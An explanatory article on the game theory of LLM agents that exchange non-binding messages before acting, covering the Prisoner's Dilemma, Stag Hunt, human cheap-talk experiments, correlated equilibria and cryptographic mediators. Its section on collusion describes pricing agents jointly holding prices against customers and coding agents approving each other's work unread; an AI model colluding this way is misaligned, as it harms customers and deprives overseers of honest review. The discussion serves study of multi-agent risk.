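# Predicting the behaviour of AI agents that communicate before they act

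## What is being predicted when AI agents talk before they act?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists have long used it to study what changes when the parties can talk first, and researchers now ask the same question about LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that chooses actions such as editing files, placing orders or setting prices. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an article by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that such agents are taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and that real-world dealings between them are about to increase.

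Agents that meet in this way can usually write to each other before they act. Most of what they write is cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind no one and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages still affect payoffs indirectly, because people respond to them.

The agents first exchange messages, and then each picks an action. In a typical experiment, from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), two agents each write one sentence. The software shows them the sentences only after both are written, and each agent then chooses between two actions. Other designs allow shorter messages, such as *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), in which four agents each broadcast a single word.

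People want to predict which action an agent will take, but letting agents talk first greatly increases the number of plans each could follow. With two actions and no messages, a player has two plans. If each side can first send one of two messages, a player has eight, because a plan now includes which message to send and which action to take after each message the other side might send. If players can send any English sentence, there are too many plans to list.

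Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and each lets an agent set its price. Every morning the agents can exchange a line of text before each posts a price. Both shops do well if both prices are high, but a shop that undercuts the other takes most of the customers. One agent writes "we will hold at $40 this week", but it can still post $35 an hour later.

Suppose two coding agents share a repository, the common store of a project's files. If one rewrites a function while the other writes code that calls the old version, some of their work is wasted. Both mostly gain from agreeing who does what, so a message like "I'm taking the login module" is easy to believe. But sharing a repository doesn't guarantee shared interests. In one test, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model tasks that could not all succeed, because each copy was told to move the same Python program to a different language.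 None was told about the others.

### Messages about intentions and messages about private information

"We will hold at $40" states an intention, while "Our supplier has raised its prices" states private information. The second statement was true or false before anyone spoke, and the speaker knows which but the listener doesn't. Both can be cheap talk, but a listener has to judge them differently.

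Farrell and Rabin's example of private information is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer wants to put a high-ability Sally in a demanding job and a low-ability Sally in an undemanding one. If Sally would also be happier in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job either way, perhaps because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Only the employer acts after the talk, and nothing said can change Sally's ability.

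The example for intentions is two colleagues who want to eat dinner together. Susan says which restaurant she is driving to, but she could still turn the car around, so she isn't revealing a hidden fact. Her colleague must also ask whether she will still want to go there if she thinks he believes her. She will, because she now expects to find him there. Her remark has changed her own incentives as well as his beliefs, which makes talk about intentions odder than talk about hidden facts.

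Some messages between agents can be checked, so they are not cheap talk. If a coding agent writes "the tests pass on my branch", its colleague can run the tests. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, treats verifiable information as a separate model with different results. In simple cases, where lying is impossible and everyone with something to show gains by showing it, players disclose the information voluntarily. Coding agents have a good deal of this kind of evidence, much more than rival sellers do.

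### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A *player* is anyone who makes a decision in the game, and an *action* is one of that player's options. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most familiar game, and 5, 3, 1 and 0 are common payoffs for it, which Lorè and colleagues also use. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

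| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the kettle sellers, cooperating means holding the high price and defecting means undercutting.

A player's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other players' actions. A *best response* is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose A believes that B will cooperate with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defecting. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, so it is A's best response whatever A believes about B.

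That makes cooperation a *strictly dominated action*, meaning it does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The alternative can be a random mix of actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the smallest case, with three actions against an opponent who goes left or right. One action scores 4 against left and 0 against right, another scores 0 against left and 4 against right, and the last scores 1 either way. Neither risky action beats the safe one against both moves, but tossing a coin between them averages 2 against each, so the safe action is dominated.

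A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, which gives them 1 each. They would each get 3 if both cooperated, but then either player could gain 2 more by defecting alone.

### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hares. They need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone. Farrell and Rabin discuss the version below, which is due to the game theorist Robert Aumann.

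| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hare hunter gets 8 instead of 7 when the other goes for stag, because nobody is competing for the hares.

No action is dominated here. Stag is the best response to a partner who hunts stag, and hare is the best response to a partner who hunts hare, so there are two equilibria without randomisation. To find the third, let *p* again be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag earns an expected 9*p*, and hunting hare earns an expected 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. These are equal when *p* = 7/8. If both hunters choose stag with that probability, neither can do better by changing, and each expects to earn 7.875.

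The same 7/8 is how likely a hunter must think the partner is to hunt stag before hunting stag is worth the risk. At 80%, the hunter should still go for hares, since the expected payoff is 7.8 for hares and 7.2 for stag. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), which tested games of this kind on students, follows the usual practice of calling the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant (better for both) and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant (safer for a player who is unsure of the other). Whether a partner's promise to hunt stag should reassure the hunter is disputed, because a partner who secretly plans to hunt hares also gains if the hunter believes it.

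Experimenters call several different games a Stag Hunt, and players' incentives depend on the payoffs. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) use the same four-player version, in which everyone gets 10 if all four hunt stag, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore gains nothing in that round by lying about it. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if each of the other three independently does so with a probability above about 67%.

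An action is *rationalizable* if it remains after repeatedly removing every action that is never a best response. Only defecting is rationalizable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while stag and hare are both rationalizable in the Stag Hunt.

A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of joint play in which each player does best by following a private recommendation drawn from a known distribution. Suppose two hunters both go after stag if a coin lands heads and after hares if it lands tails. Neither gains by disobeying the coin, and each averages 8. This example only alternates between two Nash equilibria, but some games have correlated equilibria that can't be produced that way. In Chicken, where each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, Garrido-Merchán computes a correlated equilibrium with a total payoff of 10.5, against 9.33 for the best Nash equilibrium. Blume (2025), in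 *Correlation through Language Games*, proves that public talk can produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken if what the players can say and understand is suitably limited.

### What counts as a prediction

A theory of play identifies the behaviour in a game that fits its assumptions, and sometimes only one outcome does. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is the only outcome consistent with either Nash equilibrium or rationality alone.

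In the Stag Hunt, Nash equilibrium rules out one hunter being certain to hunt stag while the other is certain to hunt hare. But the game has three equilibria, and when a game has several, "the theory alone does not predict which will occur" (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026). A single morning on which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare does not refute the theory, because in the mixed equilibrium each hunter chooses stag 7/8 of the time, and they mismatch on about 22% of mornings.

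Rationality alone doesn't rule out any of the four outcomes in the table, because a rational hunter may expect the other to hunt stag and be wrong.

Calling an outcome an equilibrium doesn't mean that agents will reach it. Garrido-Merchán writes that game theorists use a solution concept as a condition for a story about rational agents to be coherent, "with no claim that anyone will arrive there". Farrell and Rabin explain in a footnote that an "equilibrium" can be implausible because the word means only that the strategies meet certain technical conditions.

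If two LLM agents exchange friendly messages and both hunt stag, the result fits both Nash equilibrium and bare rationality. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsher test because one round of cooperation contradicts both theories, provided the payoffs in the table reflect what the players really care about. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if cooperating with a cooperator were worth more than the extra money from defecting. A failed prediction can therefore mean that the players reasoned badly or that the experimenter wrote down the wrong payoffs.

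### How an LLM agent differs from a textbook player

The doubt about payoffs is greater with LLM agents. A textbook player's payoffs are fixed by definition, but an LLM agent gets its goal partly from a prompt and partly from training. Both of the four-player Stag Hunt papers use the same line in their prompts: "Your sole objective is to maximize your personal score." That sentence may not override what training has already done to shape how the model responds to words like "cooperate", "team" or "rival". Lorè and colleagues present each of their games in six settings, among them business, international relations and a neutral one, with identical payoffs. A textbook player would treat these as the same game, but whether a language model does has to be tested.

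Its choices are also partly random. A language model assigns a score to each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them. Lorè and colleagues set it to 0.8. At that setting, if there are only two possible words and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring word is drawn about 78% of the time. The same agent with the same prompt can therefore hunt stag in one run and hare in the next. This draw happens whether or not the actions are equally good, whereas a textbook player randomises only between actions that are equally good for it, like the hunter at exactly 7/8.

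Researchers can also try to predict an agent's beliefs. In theory, a belief is a probability that somebody writes down, but an LLM agent's choice doesn't show what it believed. An agent that hunts hare may have expected its partner to hunt hare, or it may have given stag an 80% chance and correctly calculated that hare was still the better choice, or it may have misread the payoff table. Experimenters can ask the agent to explain itself. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* uses a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning before the agent names its word. But that reasoning is more text from the same model, and it may not match the process that produced the choice.

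The theory can still apply, but the match between agent and player needs to be tested. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large literature that treats LLM agents as players with strategies, payoffs and information, and their messages as signals sent before play.

### Collusion

The payoff tables leave out everyone who isn't playing. When two kettle sellers both "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their customers pay $40 instead of $35. *Collusion* is coordination among agents that benefits them at the expense of customers, rivals or the people who set their task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists it as one of three basic ways for groups of agents to go wrong, alongside miscoordination and conflict, which are failures to cooperate. Agents can also collude on things other than prices.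 For example, two coding agents that agree to approve each other's work unread are colluding against whoever asked for the review.

Collusion is *explicit* when the agents agree on it through messages. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Collusion is *tacit* when the agents reach it only by observing and responding to one another's actions. For example, one pricing agent raises its price to $40 and waits, and the other follows. If one later drops to $35, the other matches it the next day and stays at $35 until the first raises its price again. Tacit collusion needs repeated rounds, because in a single round without messages the agents have nothing to respond to. High prices alone don't prove either kind of collusion, since both shops may be paying more for kettles.

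## What can free, non-binding messages change in equilibrium?

Adding free messages to a game never removes an equilibrium that the game already had. Both players can send random messages, ignore the ones they receive, and play any Nash equilibrium of the game without messages. Neither gains by choosing its messages more carefully, because the other ignores them, or by listening, because random messages are unrelated to what the other will do. The old outcome is therefore still an equilibrium, which game theorists call a *babbling equilibrium*.

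Two hunters in the Stag Hunt can talk beforehand and still both hunt hares, without either making a mistake. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, writes that talk "(weakly) expands the set of equilibrium outcomes", meaning that it may add outcomes but never removes any. Garrido-Merchán concludes that when engineers train two agents together with a message channel, the training may have worked even if the agents end up ignoring the channel. The agents have reached one of the game's equilibria, and a bigger channel wouldn't change that.

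Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but don't expect people to babble, because people who treat messages as meaningless tend to end up eating alone. In their example, two colleagues who want to have dinner together have four places to choose from. Meeting at any of the three good restaurants is worth 3 to each. The fourth place is a poor diner at the railway station, worth only 1 to each, but it may be the obvious meeting place for a pair who can't talk. Farrell and Rabin show that if one of the colleagues, Susan, can name a good restaurant, both get 3 in every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which is one where the players would choose best responses after any message, even an unexpected one.

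The result also requires everyone to know that people believe a message when the speaker has no reason to fake it. This assumption doesn't follow from the definition of equilibrium. It comes from how people use a shared language, in which a listener may doubt a sentence but still understands it. LLM agents also start with a shared language, because they all learned from human text. Agents that invent their signals from scratch don't, and Garrido-Merchán points out that two separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes.

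### Why talk can't rescue a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Free, non-binding messages don't change the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players, A and B. Defecting is still A's best response whatever A believes about B after they talk, so A defects after every possible conversation, and so does B. The game with messages has many equilibria, because the players can send uninformative messages in many ways, but every equilibrium ends in mutual defection.

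Farrell and Rabin use two tests to explain what is wrong with a message like "I'll cooperate, and I expect you to do the same". A statement of intent is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests. She wants to go there if her colleague believes her, and she wouldn't want him to believe her if she were going somewhere else.

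The promise to cooperate fails both tests. If B believed A and cooperated, A would get 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping the promise. A also wants B to cooperate whatever A is planning, since that raises A's payoff from 0 to 3 if A cooperates and from 1 to 5 if A defects. Even if B trusted A completely, B would defect to get 5 instead of 3.

Talking can sometimes stop real prisoners from informing on each other. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one prisoner threatens to kill the other for informing, and the other believes the threat. But a credible threat changes the payoffs, so the prisoners are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Repeated rounds and binding promises also change the game.

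### Aumann's argument about the Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, both players hunting stag is an equilibrium with or without messages. Whether messages help the players reach that equilibrium is an open question. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that messages don't help.

His argument depends on what the speaker wants the listener to do. These are the speaker's payoffs from the Stag Hunt table:

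| Speaker's plan | Listener hunts stag | Listener hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8 | 7 |

A speaker who plans to hunt stag wants the listener to do the same, because the speaker then gets 9 instead of 0. A speaker who plans to hunt hare also wants the listener to hunt stag, to get 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of speaker will therefore announce "stag". The message is self-committing, since a speaker who expects the listener to hunt stag gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting hare. But it is not self-signalling, so a listener who hears it learns nothing about what the speaker plans to do.

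Hunting stag is worthwhile for the listener only if the speaker will hunt stag with a probability of at least 7/8. Suppose the listener initially puts that probability at 50%. If every speaker announces "stag", the listener's estimate stays at 50%, and the listener should hunt hare, which is worth 7.5 on average, compared with 4.5 for stag. For the announcement to raise the estimate to 7/8, a speaker who plans to hunt hare would have to admit it at least six times out of seven. That is a lot to expect from someone who gains by lying, even if the gain is only 1.

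John Harsanyi's theory of how players choose between equilibria originally gave weight both to what is best for everyone and to what is safest. According to Charness, Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's argument had convinced him to rely on safety alone.

Farrell and Rabin see the force of the argument but still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. Farrell had already given a reason in 1988, in a paper that Charness quotes. Aumann's dishonest speaker decides to hunt hare and then chooses the most useful message. A speaker who announces "stag" before deciding what to hunt, and expects to be believed, will hunt stag, because stag is then worth 9 to her and hare 8. Farrell thought Aumann's criticism compelling if players choose the action before the message, but wrote that "matters are rather unclear" if they choose the message first.

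For a textbook player, it makes no difference whether the speaker chooses an action before or after sending the message, because the listener doesn't see the action in either case and the speaker can plan both steps in advance. In one equilibrium, the listener believes the message "stag" and both players hunt stag. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. Predicting which one will occur requires evidence about how players behave.

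### What people did when Charness tested it

Charness ran the experiment in Barcelona with 252 people, mostly students, who played for money over ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one person marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play A or B", where B was equivalent to hunting stag. Some groups played without slips. In others, the sender had to fill in a decision sheet before writing the message, and the listener knew this.

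The figures below all come from one version of the game, in which a player who hunts stag alone gets 10 pesetas and two who hunt it together get 90 each. With those payoffs, stag is worth hunting if the probability that the partner also hunts it is at least 6/7, or about 86%.

| | Senders who announced stag | Of those, senders who hunted stag | Rounds in which both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
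| **No message** | – | – | 13% |
| **Message, then action** | 114 of 120 | 110 of 114 | 88% |
| **Action, then message** | 147 of 180 | 84 of 147 | 38% |

When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, nearly all did what they announced. Among senders who chose the action first, only 57% of those who announced stag had chosen it, well below the 86% a listener needs to justify hunting stag. Groups also differed. In one group of six, everybody hunted stag after every stag message, while in another, players did so in only 3 of 46 choices. Counting each group as one observation, Charness found that the action-first results differed significantly from the message-first results, but not from the results without messages.

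He also ran the message-first treatment with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. Of 90 senders, 89 announced stag, and 79 of those hunted it. That rate, 88.8%, is just above the 87.5% threshold, so the listeners who trusted them were right to do so.

In the Stag Hunt, the students seem to have told the truth because they expected the listener to believe them, which made honesty the better choice. Charness checked whether they instead felt bound by what they had written, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which senders also wrote their message first. Senders in that game were quite willing to lie in writing when it paid. Of the 90 senders, 71 announced that they would cooperate, and 7 of those 71 did.

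This counts against Aumann's claim that the message carries no information, at least when one person speaks and then acts. But his point about who gains from lying still matters. Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages at the same time. In a game with Aumann's structure, players who had both announced stag hunted it only 50% of the time. The figure was 96% in a version where a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying. Charness then ran the first game with one-way messages on his own students, and both players hunted stag in 101 of 120 rounds. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain the 50% figure. The two-way messages or differences between the groups of students could have lowered it.

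A hare hunter also gains nothing by lying in the four-player Stag Hunt of the LLM experiments, so talk that leads agents to hunt stag in that game is only weak evidence against Aumann. LLM agents also raise the problem of order in a new form, because an agent that reasons at length before writing its message may already have chosen its action, like the senders who filled in their decision sheets first.

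Hunting the stag is riskier with more players, since one defector may spoil the hunt. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested groups of nine in which each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In one of their games, the lowest effort in the group limited what everyone could earn. If all nine chose 7, each earned $1.30, but a person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Choosing 1 guaranteed 70 cents. Messages helped the groups coordinate on the best equilibrium, although the nine announcements often differed.

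### Settling a disagreement by lottery

Susan and her colleague don't mind which good restaurant they go to, but coordinating is harder when each side has a favourite. Suppose two coding agents need to use the same date format, and each has been working with a different one. An agent gets 2 if both use its own format, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if the formats don't match. Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple choosing an evening out.

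It is an equilibrium for both agents to use the same format, whichever one it is. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent uses its own format with probability 2/3. In that equilibrium, the agents fail to match 5/9 of the time and earn an average of 2/3 each, which is less than either would earn if both used the other agent's format.

If only one agent can speak, it names its own format and the other goes along. If both speak at once, each names its own format and they still haven't agreed on one. Agranov reports that people in such an experiment coordinated 48% of the time without messages, 55% when both could send one, and 95% when only one could. Farrell (1987) found a similar limit in theory in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, which studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. In the equilibrium he examined, where the firms use the same strategy,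 talk helped but couldn't coordinate them completely if there was even a small conflict of interest.

But the agents can use messages to toss a coin, and neither has to trust the other to toss it. This is a *jointly controlled lottery*, and Farrell and Rabin describe a simple one:

1. The agents agree that if they name the same word they will use A's format, and if they name different words they will use B's.
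2. Each agent picks "odd" or "even" with equal probability, and they reveal their picks at the same moment.
3. Both use the format that the rule gives.

Suppose A tries to rig the result by always writing "odd". B still writes "odd" half the time, so the words match half the time. As long as B randomises evenly, nothing A writes can change the odds, and vice versa. Neither agent gains by ignoring the result, since the other will use the chosen format and using different formats yields 0. Each agent's expected payoff is 1.5, more than twice what it gets in the mixed equilibrium. Without talk or some other shared signal, the agents could not produce this even split between the two formats.

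The agents can also choose uneven odds. If each names a number from 1 to 3 at random, they can use A's format only when the sum is divisible by three, which happens a third of the time. With a larger range of numbers, they can mix any of the game's Nash equilibria in whatever fractions they want.

The agents have to reveal their words simultaneously, because an agent that sees the other's word first can choose the outcome. Some experimental software ensures this, including the software that Lorè and colleagues used. Without such software, A can send its word encrypted, wait for B's word, and then send the key. The encryption has to prevent A from changing its word after seeing B's. Cryptographers have known how to do this kind of exchange, for tossing coins at a distance, since the early 1980s.

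The agents must also choose "odd" and "even" with equal probability, which an LLM agent may not manage by itself. If A writes "odd" 70% of the time and B knows it, B can write "even" and win with probability 0.7, which raises B's expected payoff from 1.5 to 1.7. A could fix this by calling a random number generator.

Farrell and Rabin doubt that people often settle things this way, and think each side is more likely to argue for its favourite equilibrium. Even so, they cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get from the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always give up and tell the other to choose.

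### Private advice in Chicken

A lottery over Nash equilibria still leaves some gains out of reach. Chicken shows this clearly with the payoffs below.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability *q*, which makes the other indifferent between swerving and going straight. Swerving earns 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and going straight earns 7*q*, which are equal when *q* = 2/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, or about 4.67. A coin toss between the first two equilibria gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.5.

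Now the drivers have a mediator they both trust. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver what to do without the other hearing.

A driver told to go straight knows that the other was told to swerve, because the mediator never sends both straight. Going straight earns 7 and swerving would earn 6, so the driver obeys. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to swerve or to go straight. Swerving earns an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so this driver also obeys. Each driver does best by following the advice if the other does, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than the 4.67 they would expect in the mixed equilibrium without a mediator.

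The mediator can do a little better by choosing the outcome where both swerve more often. If that outcome has probability *w* and the other two share the rest equally, each driver expects 4.5 + 1.5*w*. But as *w* rises, a driver told to swerve becomes more confident that the other will swerve too, and more tempted to go straight. At *w* = 1/2 the driver is indifferent, and above that the driver does better by ignoring the advice and going straight. An even-handed mediator can therefore get each driver at most 5.25.

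The mediator's advice works only if each driver hears it privately. If the mediator announced "you should both swerve", each driver would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. A driver privately told to swerve does so only because going straight might cause a crash. No mediator can do the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

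Non-binding messages have also done little to help people coordinate in Chicken. In an experiment that Agranov describes, pairs reached one of the two equilibria in which one player yields and the other doesn't 48% of the time without messages, and 53% of the time when one player could announce an intention.

### Doing without the mediator

Forges's *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games* describes correlated equilibrium as the appropriate concept when players can talk before they play. This suggests that players might be able to replace the mediator by talking among themselves, depending on how many of them there are and what tools they have.

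Two players who talk openly can reach only a mixture of Nash equilibria. When the conversation ends, both have seen the same words, and any private plans a player still has give it no further clue about what the other will do. Each player's action must therefore be a best response to what the conversation has led it to expect, so every conversation ends in some Nash equilibrium, and averaging over conversations gives a mixture of them. In Chicken, no such mixture gives both drivers more than 4.67. Blume shows that public talk can produce every correlated equilibrium of Chicken, but that result relies on limits to what the players can say and understand.

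Four or more players can use conversation alone to draw a set of instructions at random so that each player learns only its own, as Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992). The method also works for a two-player game if two outsiders join the conversation and help the players hide information from each other. Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) strengthened the result for four players, showing that they can reach essentially every correlated equilibrium this way without relying on threats they wouldn't want to carry out.

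Two players on their own can get the same effect with cryptography, as Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, showed in 2000. (This is Tal Rabin, not the co-author of *Cheap Talk*.) They assume that neither player has enough computing power to break the encryption. In Chicken, the players start with a public list of the three pairs of instructions, and the basic version then goes like this:

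1. A shuffles the list, encrypts every instruction separately and sends the result to B. Only A has the key.
2. B picks one encrypted pair at random. B re-encrypts A's instruction so that A can't tell which pair it came from, and adds a secret random number to B's own instruction. The type of encryption they use lets B do both without the key. B sends the pair back.
3. A decrypts its own instruction. A also decrypts B's, but sees only the instruction plus an unknown number, which is meaningless to A. A passes this on to B.
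4. B subtracts the number and reads its own instruction.

Neither player can rig the draw, because B picks blindly from a list that A has shuffled, and A's shuffle doesn't affect the odds if B picks at random. To stop cheating at other steps, each player also has to prove that it followed the rules, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else.

A player might still cheat and get caught, or stop replying after seeing an instruction it doesn't like. The other player then punishes it by choosing the action that minimizes the best payoff it can get. In Chicken, the punisher goes straight, and the other driver's best response is to swerve and get 2. A driver who obeys an instruction to swerve expects 4, so it has no reason to cheat even when it gets the less welcome instruction. The punisher also has no reason to avoid punishing, since going straight against a driver who swerves gives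 it 7.

In other games, the punishment can also hurt the punisher, so a cheat who realises this may not believe the threat. A later paper, *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, gives a version of the protocol that avoids this problem for some correlated equilibria. But Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

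People are unlikely to run such a protocol in conversation, but software agents could, since an LLM agent can call a program to do the encryption and the random draws. The full protocol of Dodis and colleagues, with its proofs, takes five messages. They estimate that the number of encryption steps is about 1.5 times the length of the list times a security setting. For the three pairs in Chicken and a setting of 100, that is about 450 steps, which is little work for a computer.

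Hubáček and Yeo object in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* that such protocols are far from ordinary conversation, and that general-purpose secure computation needs too many rounds of messages when speed matters or when it runs on a blockchain. These objections apply more strongly to long lists of instructions with complicated odds than to three pairs of instructions.

Agents that share an owner may not need cryptography. Garrido-Merchán describes a simpler mediator for software, in which a program draws a random number, uses it to look up a pair of actions in a table, and tells each agent only its own action. Rival firms' agents would need a platform that both firms trust, or the encrypted version. With either method, each agent has to work out whether the advice is worth following.

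## What can be predicted from rationality alone?

Nash equilibrium assumes that each player has correct beliefs about what the others will do, but agents that have never met may not have such beliefs. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, asked what can be predicted by assuming only that players are rational, believe each other to be rational, believe that the others believe it too, and so on. Their answer is rationalizability, a procedure for crossing out actions.

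### Crossing out actions

Each round removes the actions that are not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions, and the procedure stops when a round removes nothing. With two players, the actions removed are exactly those that are strictly dominated, so in practice one looks for dominated actions.

Suppose the two kettle sellers can each charge $40, $35 or $30. The table gives A's profit, and B's is the same with the roles reversed.

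| | B charges $40 | B charges $35 | B charges $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges $40** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **A charges $35** | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| **A charges $30** | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Charging $35 earns A more than charging $40 whatever B does, so $40 is eliminated. The $35 price survives this round because it earns 3 more than $30 if B charges $40, and only 1 less otherwise. It is therefore A's best price if B charges $40 with a probability above 1/4. But a rational B never charges $40, and $30 earns 1 more than $35 against either of B's other prices. So $35 is eliminated in the next round, and both sellers charge $30. They earn 2 each, though they would earn 6 each if both charged $40.

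Crossing out $40 requires only that the sellers are rational. Crossing out $35 also requires each seller to believe that the other is rational, since a seller that thinks its rival might foolishly charge $40 can sensibly charge $35. Games that take more rounds need longer chains of belief, in which A believes that B believes that A is rational, and so on. *Common belief in rationality* is the assumption that the whole chain holds. The players must also know each other's payoffs.

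In the Stag Hunt the procedure removes no actions, because each action is the best response to a partner who does the same. One hunter may go after stag while the other goes after hares, each wrongly expecting the other to make the same choice. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, notes that rationalizability doesn't restrict behaviour in the Battle of the Sexes either, so the two coding agents can't use it to choose a date format.

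### What Nash equilibrium adds

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player's probabilities about the others' actions a *conjecture*. They show that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture.

For the proof, suppose B thinks A might hunt stag. B knows that A is rational and knows what A expects, so stag must be a best response to A's expectations. The same reasoning applies to every action that either player thinks possible, so each conjecture contains only best responses to the other, as in a Nash equilibrium. The mismatched hunters' conjectures do not meet this condition. If the stag hunter knew that her partner expected her to hunt hares, she would also know that he was hunting hares himself.

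Players can be at an equilibrium without common belief in rationality. Aumann and Brandenburger show that if each player knows what the other will do, both need only be rational, and neither has to believe that the other is. In one of their examples, a player thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner is irrational, but she knows which action he will take, and the two are still at an equilibrium.

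With three or more players the conditions are harder to meet, partly because two players can disagree about a third. The theorem then requires a *common prior*, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs. It also requires that everyone knows the conjectures, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck.

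In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses compare what happens under different assumptions about beliefs when players follow a single instruction, roughly "use this strategy if you believe that no other would do better". Players reach a Nash equilibrium if they share a common prior and their beliefs about others don't depend on their own strategy. If they share a common prior but those beliefs do depend on their own strategy, they reach a correlated equilibrium. If their priors can differ, they may play any rationalizable strategy.

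### Why talk alone rules nothing out

Players can't reliably learn each other's conjectures just by talking, because a player who hears a statement learns only what the other said, which may not be what the other believes. Farrell showed in 1988 that even unlimited talk doesn't guarantee an equilibrium unless we assume the players are already in equilibrium in the larger game that includes the talking, an assumption that Crawford calls "question-begging". According to *Communication, Risk and Efficiency*, Farrell's argument applies even to games with only one Nash equilibrium.

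Suppose hunter A can send hunter B one word, "stag" or "hare", before they both choose what to hunt. A sends "stag", but B hunts hares anyway. This is rational if B thinks that A chose the word arbitrarily and will hunt hares. A could rationally do that if A thinks that B will ignore the message and hunt hares, because then hares are A's best choice and it makes no difference which word A sends. B does ignore it and hunt hares, so the beliefs support each other and both hunters are rational.

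B could even take each message to mean its opposite. A might say "stag" but hunt hares if A thinks B always hunts hares, or say "hare" but hunt stag if A thinks B always hunts stag. If B believes A is doing one of these, B should hunt hares on hearing "stag" and stag on hearing "hare".

In any game, a player can rationally do anything after any message that it could rationally do without communication, because it may believe that the words mean nothing or mean something strange. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with Sally, a job applicant who could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as the employer understands the code.

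### Giving words an agreed meaning

To predict behaviour, a theorist has to assume something about language as well as rationality. Farrell and Rabin, for example, assume that a listener may doubt a message but won't misunderstand it.

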